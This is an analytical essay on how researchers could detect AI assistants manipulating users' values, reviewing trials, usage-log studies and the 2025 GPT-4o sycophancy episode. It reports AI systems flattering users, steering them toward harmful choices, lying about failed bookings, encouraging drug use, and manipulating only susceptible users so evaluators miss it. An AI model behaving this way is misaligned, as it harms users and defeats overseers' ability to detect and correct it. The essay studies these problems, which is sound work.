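Under the epistemic-integrity constraint, factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. Suppose Maya is cheerful after eight rehearsals in ten and knows this in January. For a year, her assistant mentions the drive to rehearsal but never the journey home, and she then guesses four in ten. Her error has grown by 40 percentage points, and the assistant has violated the constraint without saying anything false.

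The overworked man's case may be different. Suppose he began by believing that half of the people who take a holiday lose an account, when the true figure is one in twenty. His assistant mentions only the holidays that went well, and he ends up believing that nobody loses an account. His error has fallen from 45 percentage points to 5, so his assistant satisfies the constraint. This formal rule therefore distinguishes two people with identical scores by using facts about the world, as the comparison of Bob and Diana suggests it must. But it permits a misleading method whenever the person ends up with more accurate beliefs. It also does little to restrict praise, which can change what someone cares about without giving them any false belief.

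The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, has no formula yet. When an AI is unsure what a person wants, it should favour actions that keep her options open, including her ability to develop new preferences and beliefs. The constraint might have protected Maya early in the year, but by December she was wholehearted and easy to predict, so the assistant had little uncertainty left to make it cautious.

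Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch and leave others to settle the distance measures, tolerances and baselines. They accept that a baseline of non-intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and they don't claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones. A patient benevolent manipulator could satisfy the constraints on endorsement and coherence by changing Maya thoroughly and evenly, and could satisfy the constraint on factual beliefs by relying on praise. Whether the constraint on bounded influence would still stop it depends on the limit and baseline the developer chooses.

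## Controlled experiments on AI influence, wants and well-being

A formal model can assume that an assistant moves Maya's preference by 0.75 points a month. To learn whether real assistants do anything similar, researchers have to randomly assign who uses one. The control group serves as the inaction baseline because it shows how similar people develop without the AI. To detect a change like Maya's, an experiment would also need to measure both people's values and their satisfaction, before and after the AI influences them.

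### Advice and well-being

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

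At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of the people who had asked for advice reported following it. The chatbot tended to make suggestions to the control group too, about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of that group reported following them. People acted on high-stakes advice about as often as on trivial advice. Those who had discussed their careers were the least likely to follow the advice, at about 65 per cent. When the model had personal details about the user, the rate rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

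The advice did little for well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points below the control group. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed their advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed tips about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change act on suggestions and feel better for reasons unrelated to the advice.

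This study has random assignment, a baseline and a follow-up, but its questionnaires had no questions about what people value. Participants' values could therefore have changed even though the study found no lasting effect on well-being. If an assistant made someone's life 3 points worse by their earlier standards and made them 3 points easier to please, their reported satisfaction would stay the same. The control group had also talked to an AI, so the trial could not detect any effect that the two kinds of conversation share.

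A longer trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot talks to students about their feelings and suggests exercises. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list and surveyed them four times over six weeks. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. These students also reported less loneliness and more belonging and resilience. The trial detected no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

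These results are less secure than they look. Many of the p-values for the benefits lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and the trial tested more than a dozen outcomes, so chance may account for some of the benefits. The students on the waiting list had no substitute for the app, so part of the difference may come from app users receiving attention or expecting to feel better. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who ran recruitment and data collection declared no such interest.

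Even a reliable result would not show what had improved. One of the app's exercises asks students to note three good things. After six weeks of this, a student may have better days or may count more of an ordinary day as good. Few people would object to either change, but the questionnaires would record both as the same gain. An app might reduce reported loneliness just as well by teaching students to expect less from their friends.

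Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came close to asking the right questions in *Tailored to you*. In their trial, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of the user's answers to an intake questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user. The questionnaire asked people how important achievement, benevolence, self-direction and other values were as guiding principles in their lives. It also asked how much they cared about making progress over the next five years in areas including their careers and creative hobbies.

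An evaluator would want to ask Maya almost the same questions in January. But the researchers asked them only once, to screen participants and to help personalise one group's model. Repeating the questionnaire on the fifth day would have shown whether personalisation changed people's values. It would still have been hard to tell whether using an AI at all changed them, because all three groups used one. The trial also had no scale of overall well-being.

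Akbulut and colleagues did ask twice about narrower standards for what is acceptable to seek from a chatbot. After five days, people were more accepting of getting advice, emotional care and friendship from AI, and of sharing intimate information with it. The average shift ranged from 0.17 points for advice to 0.74 for intimate information. The study had no group that used no AI, so some of this shift may come from answering the same questions twice. People in two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose model had the questionnaire answers. The researchers suggest that this model's machine-like knowledge of users made it a less natural substitute for a person.

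Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they did with the advice, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, had access to hospital records. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a public hospital in China, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing their doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to safeguards that AI developers adopt partly to limit their legal liability, since recommending a drug exposes a company to more risk than recommending a test.

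The slant also affected treatment. Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 87 per cent, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those who used it, the effect per user was about six times as large, or roughly 27 points for prescriptions and 16 for tests.

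Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the patients were better off overall. The chatbot may have steered them away from unnecessary drugs or from useful ones, and the extra tests may not have been worth their cost. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although these survey estimates are imprecise. Lower satisfaction doesn't show that they were worse off, because a patient who knows more may enjoy the appointment less and still receive better care. The worry in Maya's case was the reverse, that her satisfaction might rise without her life improving.

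In the months after the experiment, the fall in prescriptions faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests. They may have learned something lasting about the usefulness of tests or come to like having them, and the hospital's records don't show which.

### Changed wants and beliefs

A second group of experiments directly measures what people want or believe, and mostly does not measure well-being. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Participants scored each of four possible solutions out of 10, discussed them with GPT-4o, and scored them again. For one group, the model was a neutral assistant. For a second group, it had secret instructions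 to steer them towards a particular bad option. For a third, it had these instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28.3 per cent according to the paper's results section and 35.8 per cent according to its abstract, a large gap either way. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistants and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. Giving an assistant a list of tactics made almost no difference, which suggests that a model with a goal can find effective methods without being given them.

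Sabour and colleagues could call these changes harmful because they had written the buyer's needs into the scenario. If the imaginary buyer has a fixed budget, a tracker that costs more than that is a bad choice whatever the participant thinks after the conversation. The assigned needs were the standard for judging the change, as Maya's January values would be, except that no conversation could alter them. The study measured preferences among four options and had no follow-up, so it cannot show whether anyone's lasting standards changed.

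The experiment gives a reason to be cautious about asking users, because an evaluator who relied on their ratings would have noticed little wrong. In the emotional problems, 86.4 per cent of people with the basic manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent of those with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the figures were 86.8 and 97.5 per cent.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) includes benevolent manipulation as a separate condition. The researchers collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as making overwork seem normal, some had a benevolent one, such as encouraging rest, and some had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100. For example, those who asked whether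 to spend more time on their career or improve their quality of life rated the statement that overworking can improve life outcomes.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing automated detectors of manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's minds. Of nine scores, only the rating of the conversation's overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the change. That correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. The scores for particular failings, such as deceptive or manipulative language, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A reviewer who checks transcripts for manipulative phrases may therefore pass a conversation that changed someone's mind considerably and flag one that had no effect. GPT-4o both held the conversations and scored them, so other judges might do better.

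Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations between predicted and actual change of 0.38 to 0.46. The correlations were weakest, at 0.18 to 0.34, for assistants that combined personal details with a benevolent aim. For three of the four models, however, the size of the prediction errors did not differ significantly between conditions, so this is weak evidence that a benevolent manipulator would be harder to monitor. Each participant had only one conversation. The background questionnaire asked about values, but the researchers used the answers to personalise the assistant.

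Maya's assistant relied heavily on praise. Researchers have studied a related behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. According to a HealthDay news report on the study, *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the chatbots tended to go along even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

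Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments in which people consulted either a flattering or a less agreeable AI about a personal conflict. Those who used the flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. The experiments measured the effect of a single interaction on one dispute, so they don't show that anyone became a less conciliatory person. A later study by Ibrahim and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), examined longer exposure. If its participants' friends had changed little, the participants may have begun to judge them by a different standard, just as Maya came to score the same life with the orchestra at 3 instead of 7.

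Addiction researchers distinguish wanting something from liking it, because a person may crave a drug that gives them less and less pleasure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, apply this distinction to chatbots that behave as if they want a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, so they could compare the effects of different strengths. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting by signs such as attachment to it, distress at losing it and the intention to seek AI companionship.

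Relationship-seeking AI raised people's intention to seek companionship from AI by 5.83 points, and the effect depended on the dose. People who were more distressed at parting from the AI were also more likely to seek it out later. With repeated use, people liked the AI less but showed more signs of wanting it. Kirk and colleagues also measured emotional and social health and found no lasting improvements from the AI. Their study comes closer than the others to what Maya's case requires, because it follows both wants and well-being over time in randomly assigned groups. But the wants it tracks are for the AI itself, and an assistant could make someone indifferent to music without making them fonder of the assistant.

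### Training on approval

The manipulative assistants in these studies were mostly following researchers' instructions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead investigated whether a model would learn to manipulate if its training simply rewarded users' approval. Language models played the users in settings such as therapy-like conversations, help with bookings and advice about risky choices. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the assistant to produce more of the replies that these simulated users approved of.

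The assistant learned to do whatever pleased users who were easy to sway. It told people that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and it encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through a week at work. The training aimed for approval and contained no instruction to deceive or harm anyone. That aim is closer to the aim of Maya's assistant than the secret instructions in the study by Sabour and colleagues are.

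In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible in this way. The assistant learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and manipulated them while treating everyone else normally. An evaluator would struggle to notice this, because a random sample of 20 conversations has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of including no susceptible users, and a sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance. Average ratings would not reveal the manipulation either, since the manipulated users rate the assistant well.

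Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to remove bad examples from the training data. Both helped in some cases but sometimes produced subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the manipulation. Because the researchers wrote some users to be susceptible, we can't infer from the experiments how many real people would respond the same way. But the experiments show that training on approval can select for manipulation, even if whoever chose that training wanted only to please users.

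### Four weeks without Facebook

Economists faced a version of this measurement problem before chatbots became common. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied Facebook users in the weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept roughly that much or less, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest.

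Deactivating Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day and slightly raised an index of subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterward, the people who had deactivated it used Facebook less than the control group did. They also asked for less money to give it up again.

If people had known from the start what Facebook was worth to them, four weeks without it should not have changed the price they put on it much. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual estimates of Facebook's benefits to people, which rely on the price current users put on it, may be too high. That is reasonable if the break taught people what life without Facebook is like. But the break may instead have weakened a habit, so that people wanted Facebook less without learning anything about it. The later price would then reflect a change of taste, and an economist would need some further reason to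 trust it over the earlier one.

The trials of AI advice could copy two features of the experiment. First, the researchers measured both how people felt and how much they valued the thing in question, and they measured how much people valued it again after their circumstances had changed. Second, they learned about an influence by removing it. For an assistant that people already use, this may be easier than finding a control group that has never talked to one.

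### A trial of Maya's case

Suppose researchers recruit people who, like Maya, have a demanding hobby and a promotion within reach, and randomly assign them to one of three groups for a year. The first group has no assistant. The second has a candid assistant that gives the reasons on both sides and leaves the choice to the user. The third has an assistant that tries to maximise the user's satisfaction and may choose what to praise and what to leave out. The candid group is necessary because people who learn more about management may change their minds for good reasons. A difference between the second and third groups would therefore reflect the effect of steering beyond that of honest advice.

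In January, everyone divides a fixed number of points among the things that matter to them. In December, they do so again, and the researchers also record what each person's life contains, using attendance at rehearsals, working hours and similar evidence as well as people's own reports. Each life can then have a score by the weights of either date. If w is the weight on music and 1 − w the weight on the career, the score is

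S = w × music + (1 − w) × career.

Maya's original scores fit this formula if she puts two-thirds of her weight on music in January and none in December.

| | Music | Career | Score by January weights | Score by December weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life without the assistant | 9 | 3 | ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 3 = 7 | 0 × 9 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Life with the assistant | 1.5 | 9 | ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 9 = 4 | 0 × 1.5 + 1 × 9 = 9 |

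No one can observe the same Maya with and without the assistant, so the average life in the first row has to come from the control group. The method's advantage is that Maya states her January weights in January, so nobody has to recall or imagine values they no longer hold. Its accuracy depends on whether people can describe what matters to them in numbers, and on whether the list leaves out something important. Someone may give music a high weight, for example, and later find that she mainly cared about the friends it brought her.

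At the end of the year the researchers withdraw both assistants and explain what each one did. Six months later they measure the weights again. The next table gives invented averages for the weight on music and for satisfaction in December.

| Group | Weight in January | Weight in December | Weight six months later | Satisfaction in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
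| Candid assistant | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.3 |
| Steering assistant | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 8.2 |

The steering assistant is the best of the three when judged by satisfaction. The candid assistant moved people's weights by 0.05 compared with no assistant, and steering moved them by a further 0.40. People recovered 0.25 of that 0.40 once they knew what had happened and the praise had stopped. The remaining 0.15 might be a lasting effect of manipulation, or the result of a year in a job they came to enjoy. The researchers could separate these by comparing people in the steering group with people in the candid group who had also taken the promotion, although the two sets might differ in other ways.

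A fourth group could have an assistant that steered people towards music, to test whether people are equally grateful for being steered in either direction. If those steered towards the career regretted it much more often after learning the truth, that would count against the career by the standards of the people who had come to prefer it.

The trial would need to be fairly large. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, requires about 15.7 / d² people in each group. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 people per group, or 1,170 for three groups, before allowing for people who drop out over a year. A difference of 0.1 would require 1,570 per group.

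Ethics limits these experiments more than size does, because researchers could hardly justify spending a year weakening people's attachment to something they love. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems and screened out people with reported health conditions, while Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. Both teams told participants the truth afterwards, but telling Maya the truth might not bring back her love of music. A more acceptable trial would last weeks and concern something minor, such as which of two new evening classes people come to prefer. Participants would agree beforehand that their assistant might try to sway them. The trial could measure how steering works, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from a six-week-old interest in pottery to music that someone has played for 20 years.

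Companies could avoid part of the difficulty because they already compare versions of their products on randomly chosen users. A developer could ask a sample of those users what matters to them before and after such a comparison. This could show whether one version was changing people's values, without the developer having to build an assistant for the experiment.

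## Records of real use and surveys

Most trials of AI influence last days or weeks, and some use invented problems. But companies have records of millions of conversations about people's own jobs, illnesses and marriages. These records have no control group, but they can give some idea of how often assistants influence people in worrying ways, and whether those people approve.

### One and a half million conversations

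For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could lead someone to less accurate beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions, so that no researcher had to read a particular person's conversation.

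A transcript seldom shows what someone valued before the conversation began, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. For values, this means how far the user handed moral judgement over to Claude. Anthropic's example of distorted values, which resembles Maya's year, is someone deciding whether to quit a job who starts to give titles and pay more weight than the creative fulfilment they actually care about.

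The first column of figures in the table comes from the December sample. The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. "Baseline" is the share of thumbs-up ratings in that whole set.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, December 2025 | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where the distortion seemed to have taken hold |
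|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each dimension. Moderate or severe potential appeared in 8 to 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers calculate that, at the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them.

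The severe rates are rough estimates. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is fairly easy on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can distort the results. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe ratings for beliefs. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

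The researchers would probably have rated Maya's conversations "mild" at most. She asked how to spend a free weekend, and the assistant suggested a course. In the conversations with high potential, users typically asked for verdicts ("am I wrong?") or scripts ("what should I say?") and accepted what they got. Anthropic stresses that these users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Maya didn't ask anybody to tell her what to value. Because the researchers rated each conversation separately, they couldn't see an influence that built up over a year.

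### When approval falls and when it doesn't

The ratings are the most direct evidence available on whether approval tracks benefit. People liked the risky conversations at the time, but approval dropped below the baseline where they seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements. On first reading this is reassuring, because it could mean that users eventually notice a bad influence and rate it lower.

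But for values and actions, the researchers usually recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. Suppose an assistant changes the values of 1,000 people, of whom 900 are content and 100 regret it and say so. If 80 per cent of the contented and 30 per cent of the regretful give a thumbs-up, approval among all 1,000 is 75 per cent. But the researchers would identify only the 100 who regret it, missing Maya and the rest of the 900, and would report approval of 30 per cent.

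In the December sample, the researchers found no case in which a distortion of values had taken hold. They say there may still have been some, because people may regret something without returning to tell the chatbot, or may lose sight of their own values without realising it for years.

Beliefs are different because the researchers could recognise a case even when the user expressed no regret. They looked for people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and found signs of this in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users still believed the theories, and such conversations had above-average ratings in the feedback data.

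Here users' approval was clearly not a reliable sign of benefit, and we can tell because truth and financial loss can be judged without relying on the user's opinion. But a language model classified beliefs as false from the transcript alone, so some of the suspicions about partners and employers may have been correct. The researchers had no comparable standard for cases like Maya's, where a changed value does no visible damage.

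The high ratings for risky conversations also have more than one possible explanation. People who ask an AI to make their decisions may tend to give high ratings, or may have arrived in distress and been grateful for any answer. Few users rate anything, and those who do tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves.

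If users do tend to approve of such replies, training might produce more of them. The researchers tested this with 360 artificial prompts written to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and chose the best with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which reply people would prefer. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it was probably a better guide than raw thumbs-up data, but it still didn't filter out the behaviour.

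In the feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had grown more willing to discuss private matters, or different people had started leaving feedback.

Following the same people over time would help. *Who's in Charge?* cites 2025 research by OpenAI and MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT, in which Phang and colleagues examined records of use and ran a randomised trial on emotional well-being. With both, researchers can check whether a pattern in the records is causal or coincidental. But the trial measured how people felt, which for Maya is only the bottom row of the table.

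### A model that users liked too much

Users' approval contributed to the faults of a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April, and the new version began to endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had produced a model that was supportive but disingenuous.

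Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI said that before release, its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

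According to the newsletter Interconnects, the trial with users measured the time they spent and the ratings they gave. OpenAI was therefore using thumbs-up ratings to check a model partly trained on thumbs-up ratings. Such a check can confirm that the training worked, but it can't reveal that the training had the wrong goal. The testers who sensed a problem had the job of judging the model's behaviour, and the model wasn't flattering them about their own lives.

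OpenAI said it would correct the fault by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people tire of or come to regret. It would not protect Maya, because in the formal models her lasting satisfaction made changing her worthwhile.

A few months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. The first measure is an improvement, since it refers to an aim the user had before the conversation. But Maya would count as a success on both measures, because she came for help with a tired evening, got it every time, and came back every day.

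### Defending GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again in the days before, partly over the colder personality of its replacement.

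On one reading, these users were defending something good. OpenAI (2026) said subscribers had asked for more time to move their work, including creative brainstorming, to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some of the August complaints were ordinary ones about a worse product. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) mentions shorter answers, slower responses and tighter limits on use. A novelist who finds that the new model suggests duller plots has the same aim as before and a worse tool for it, so her complaint can be explained without a change in her values.

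On the other reading, the product had created the attachment that its users then cited as evidence of its worth. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become genuinely attached to it. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, enthusiasts in San Francisco also held a mock funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a mourner as saying, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". If the mourner meant it, the model had helped shape the person praising its influence, just as Maya's assistant has helped shape her when she recommends it.

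The two readings are compatible. Friends also create the attachment that makes us miss them, and nobody concludes that friendship is worthless. If anything counts against GPT-4o, it is how the model won people over, and flattery is a worse way to do so than wit or useful advice. The protests can't show which of these mattered most, because people who loved the model for its flattery would sign the same petition as people who loved it for its ideas.

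The protests also do not show how common either attitude was, since indifferent people had no reason to write. OpenAI's figure, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, may understate demand for the model, because after August 2025 the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. If the figure refers to all users, and one in twenty was paying, then 2 per cent of those who could choose the model still did so daily.

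Like the economists who paid people to leave Facebook, OpenAI could have asked GPT-4o's regular users how they were doing and what they cared about before it retired the model in February, then asked again six months later. If they were seeing more of their friends and no longer missed the model, that would support the second reading. But it would not be conclusive, because people also stop missing good things that they can't have.

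### Users who know they are being flattered

Maya doesn't know what her assistant is doing, but many ChatGPT users notice when theirs is sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how these users find out. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. They read a selection closely to identify themes, then estimated how common each theme was by searching for related words.

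Some users tested whether the chatbot was flattering them. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed ideas that he knew were bad and found that it supported them all. Others posed as a different person, asked a rival chatbot the same question, or asked a question twice with opposite hints about the answer they wanted. Once they had noticed the flattery, users told the model to be critical, phrased their questions neutrally, skipped over the compliments, or stopped using it.

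These methods work best against undeserved praise. Maya's reports may well have been good, so a trap of this kind would not have exposed the praise she received for them. It also wouldn't have revealed that the assistant never mentioned her good mood after rehearsals. Some users recommend asking the model what they are overlooking, which might have revealed the omission. But people seldom ask that unless they already suspect something, and those who suspect nothing don't post about it, so we can't tell from the forum what share of flattered users ever notice.

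Noshin and colleagues also found users who recognised the flattery and wanted it. Several compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some psychotherapists offer, and some who had lived with trauma or isolation credited it with saving their lives. Their approval is stronger evidence than Maya's because they have some idea how the method works, but it still rests on their own accounts of their recovery. Another user described losing all motivation when he realised that his confidence in a project had rested on ChatGPT's encouragement. Until then, he would presumably have been as grateful as the others.

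Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96 per cent of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and 9.46 per cent expressed serious concern. These figures are weak evidence of what users in general think, because counting words is a crude measure of attitudes, as the researchers acknowledge, and the forum attracts people with strong views about ChatGPT.

### How often people change their answers anyway

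Suppose a survey finds that a quarter of an assistant's users now answer a moral question differently than they did last month. Before we blame the assistant, we need to know how many people would have changed their answer without it.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for one kind of question. They asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks, making 60 choices in each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details reordered and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

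The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These participants gave an answer other than their usual one about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when the considerations were balanced. Those who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

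A simple before-and-after survey would record changed answers at higher rates than those. If a person gives their unusual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), because either one may be the unusual one. This probability is about 11 per cent for p = 0.06 and 32 per cent for p = 0.20. (The figures are lower if a few people give most of the unusual answers.) So on a hard question, finding that a quarter of users had changed their answers would be no evidence of influence.

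The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 1,000 people split evenly between two answers and waver at the higher rate, about 320 will give a different answer the second time, with 160 moving each way. If an assistant favours the first answer, perhaps 200 people will move towards it and 120 away. The number of changes is still 320, but the net movement is 80. This comparison works only if the assistant pushes everyone the same way. An assistant that steered Maya towards her career and her neighbour towards his garden could produce no net movement, so researchers would have to compare each person's change with that person's own record of wavering.

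So researchers testing an assistant like Maya's should ask about her values several times in January, before she has it. If her weight on music ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 in that time, a weight of 0.60 in December would not be evidence of a change, while a weight of 0.20 would be hard to attribute to chance.

Some of the variation that Keswani and colleagues found was not random. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models for sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some participants relied increasingly on the consideration that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, and they argue that an AI should follow the second sort of change and ignore the first. Maya's values also narrowed, from two things to one. An evaluator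 who saw only her choices would also have to consider whether the AI had changed her values, and would be no better able to tell which explanation was right.

The study has limits as a baseline for her case. It covers days, not a year, and the choices were hypothetical and about strangers. More than two-thirds of the original participants are missing from the analysis, and people who drop out of a survey may be more changeable than those who finish it.

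### Asking whether people would accept the change

Researchers can also survey people on whether they would want an influence like the one on Maya. The closest existing questions are about the experience machine and nudges, and the answers to both depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case in a 2010 survey. He asked people whether they would leave the machine for reality if they learned they had been living in it all along. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value contact with reality, most should want to leave it, but many preferred to stay. De Brigard attributes this to people's reluctance to give up the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

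In surveys that Sunstein published in 2016, people often preferred nudges that inform them to nudges that work without their thinking about it. Many switched when he asked them to assume that the second kind worked much better. They could judge "better" by a goal that the nudge didn't change, such as saving for retirement. If an AI changes the goal itself, a respondent who reads that it "works better" has to guess whose standard is meant.

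A survey about AI that changes people's values could use De Brigard's reversal. Researchers would ask one group whether they would accept an assistant that made them more satisfied by changing what they cared about. They would ask a second group to imagine learning that an assistant had done this to them ten years ago, and then ask whether they would want their old values back. If most people in both groups said no, their answers would mainly show that people favour whatever values they already have. A third group could consider the same change brought about by open argument. If they accepted it much more often than the first group did, the difference would measure how much people object to the manipulation itself rather than to the change.
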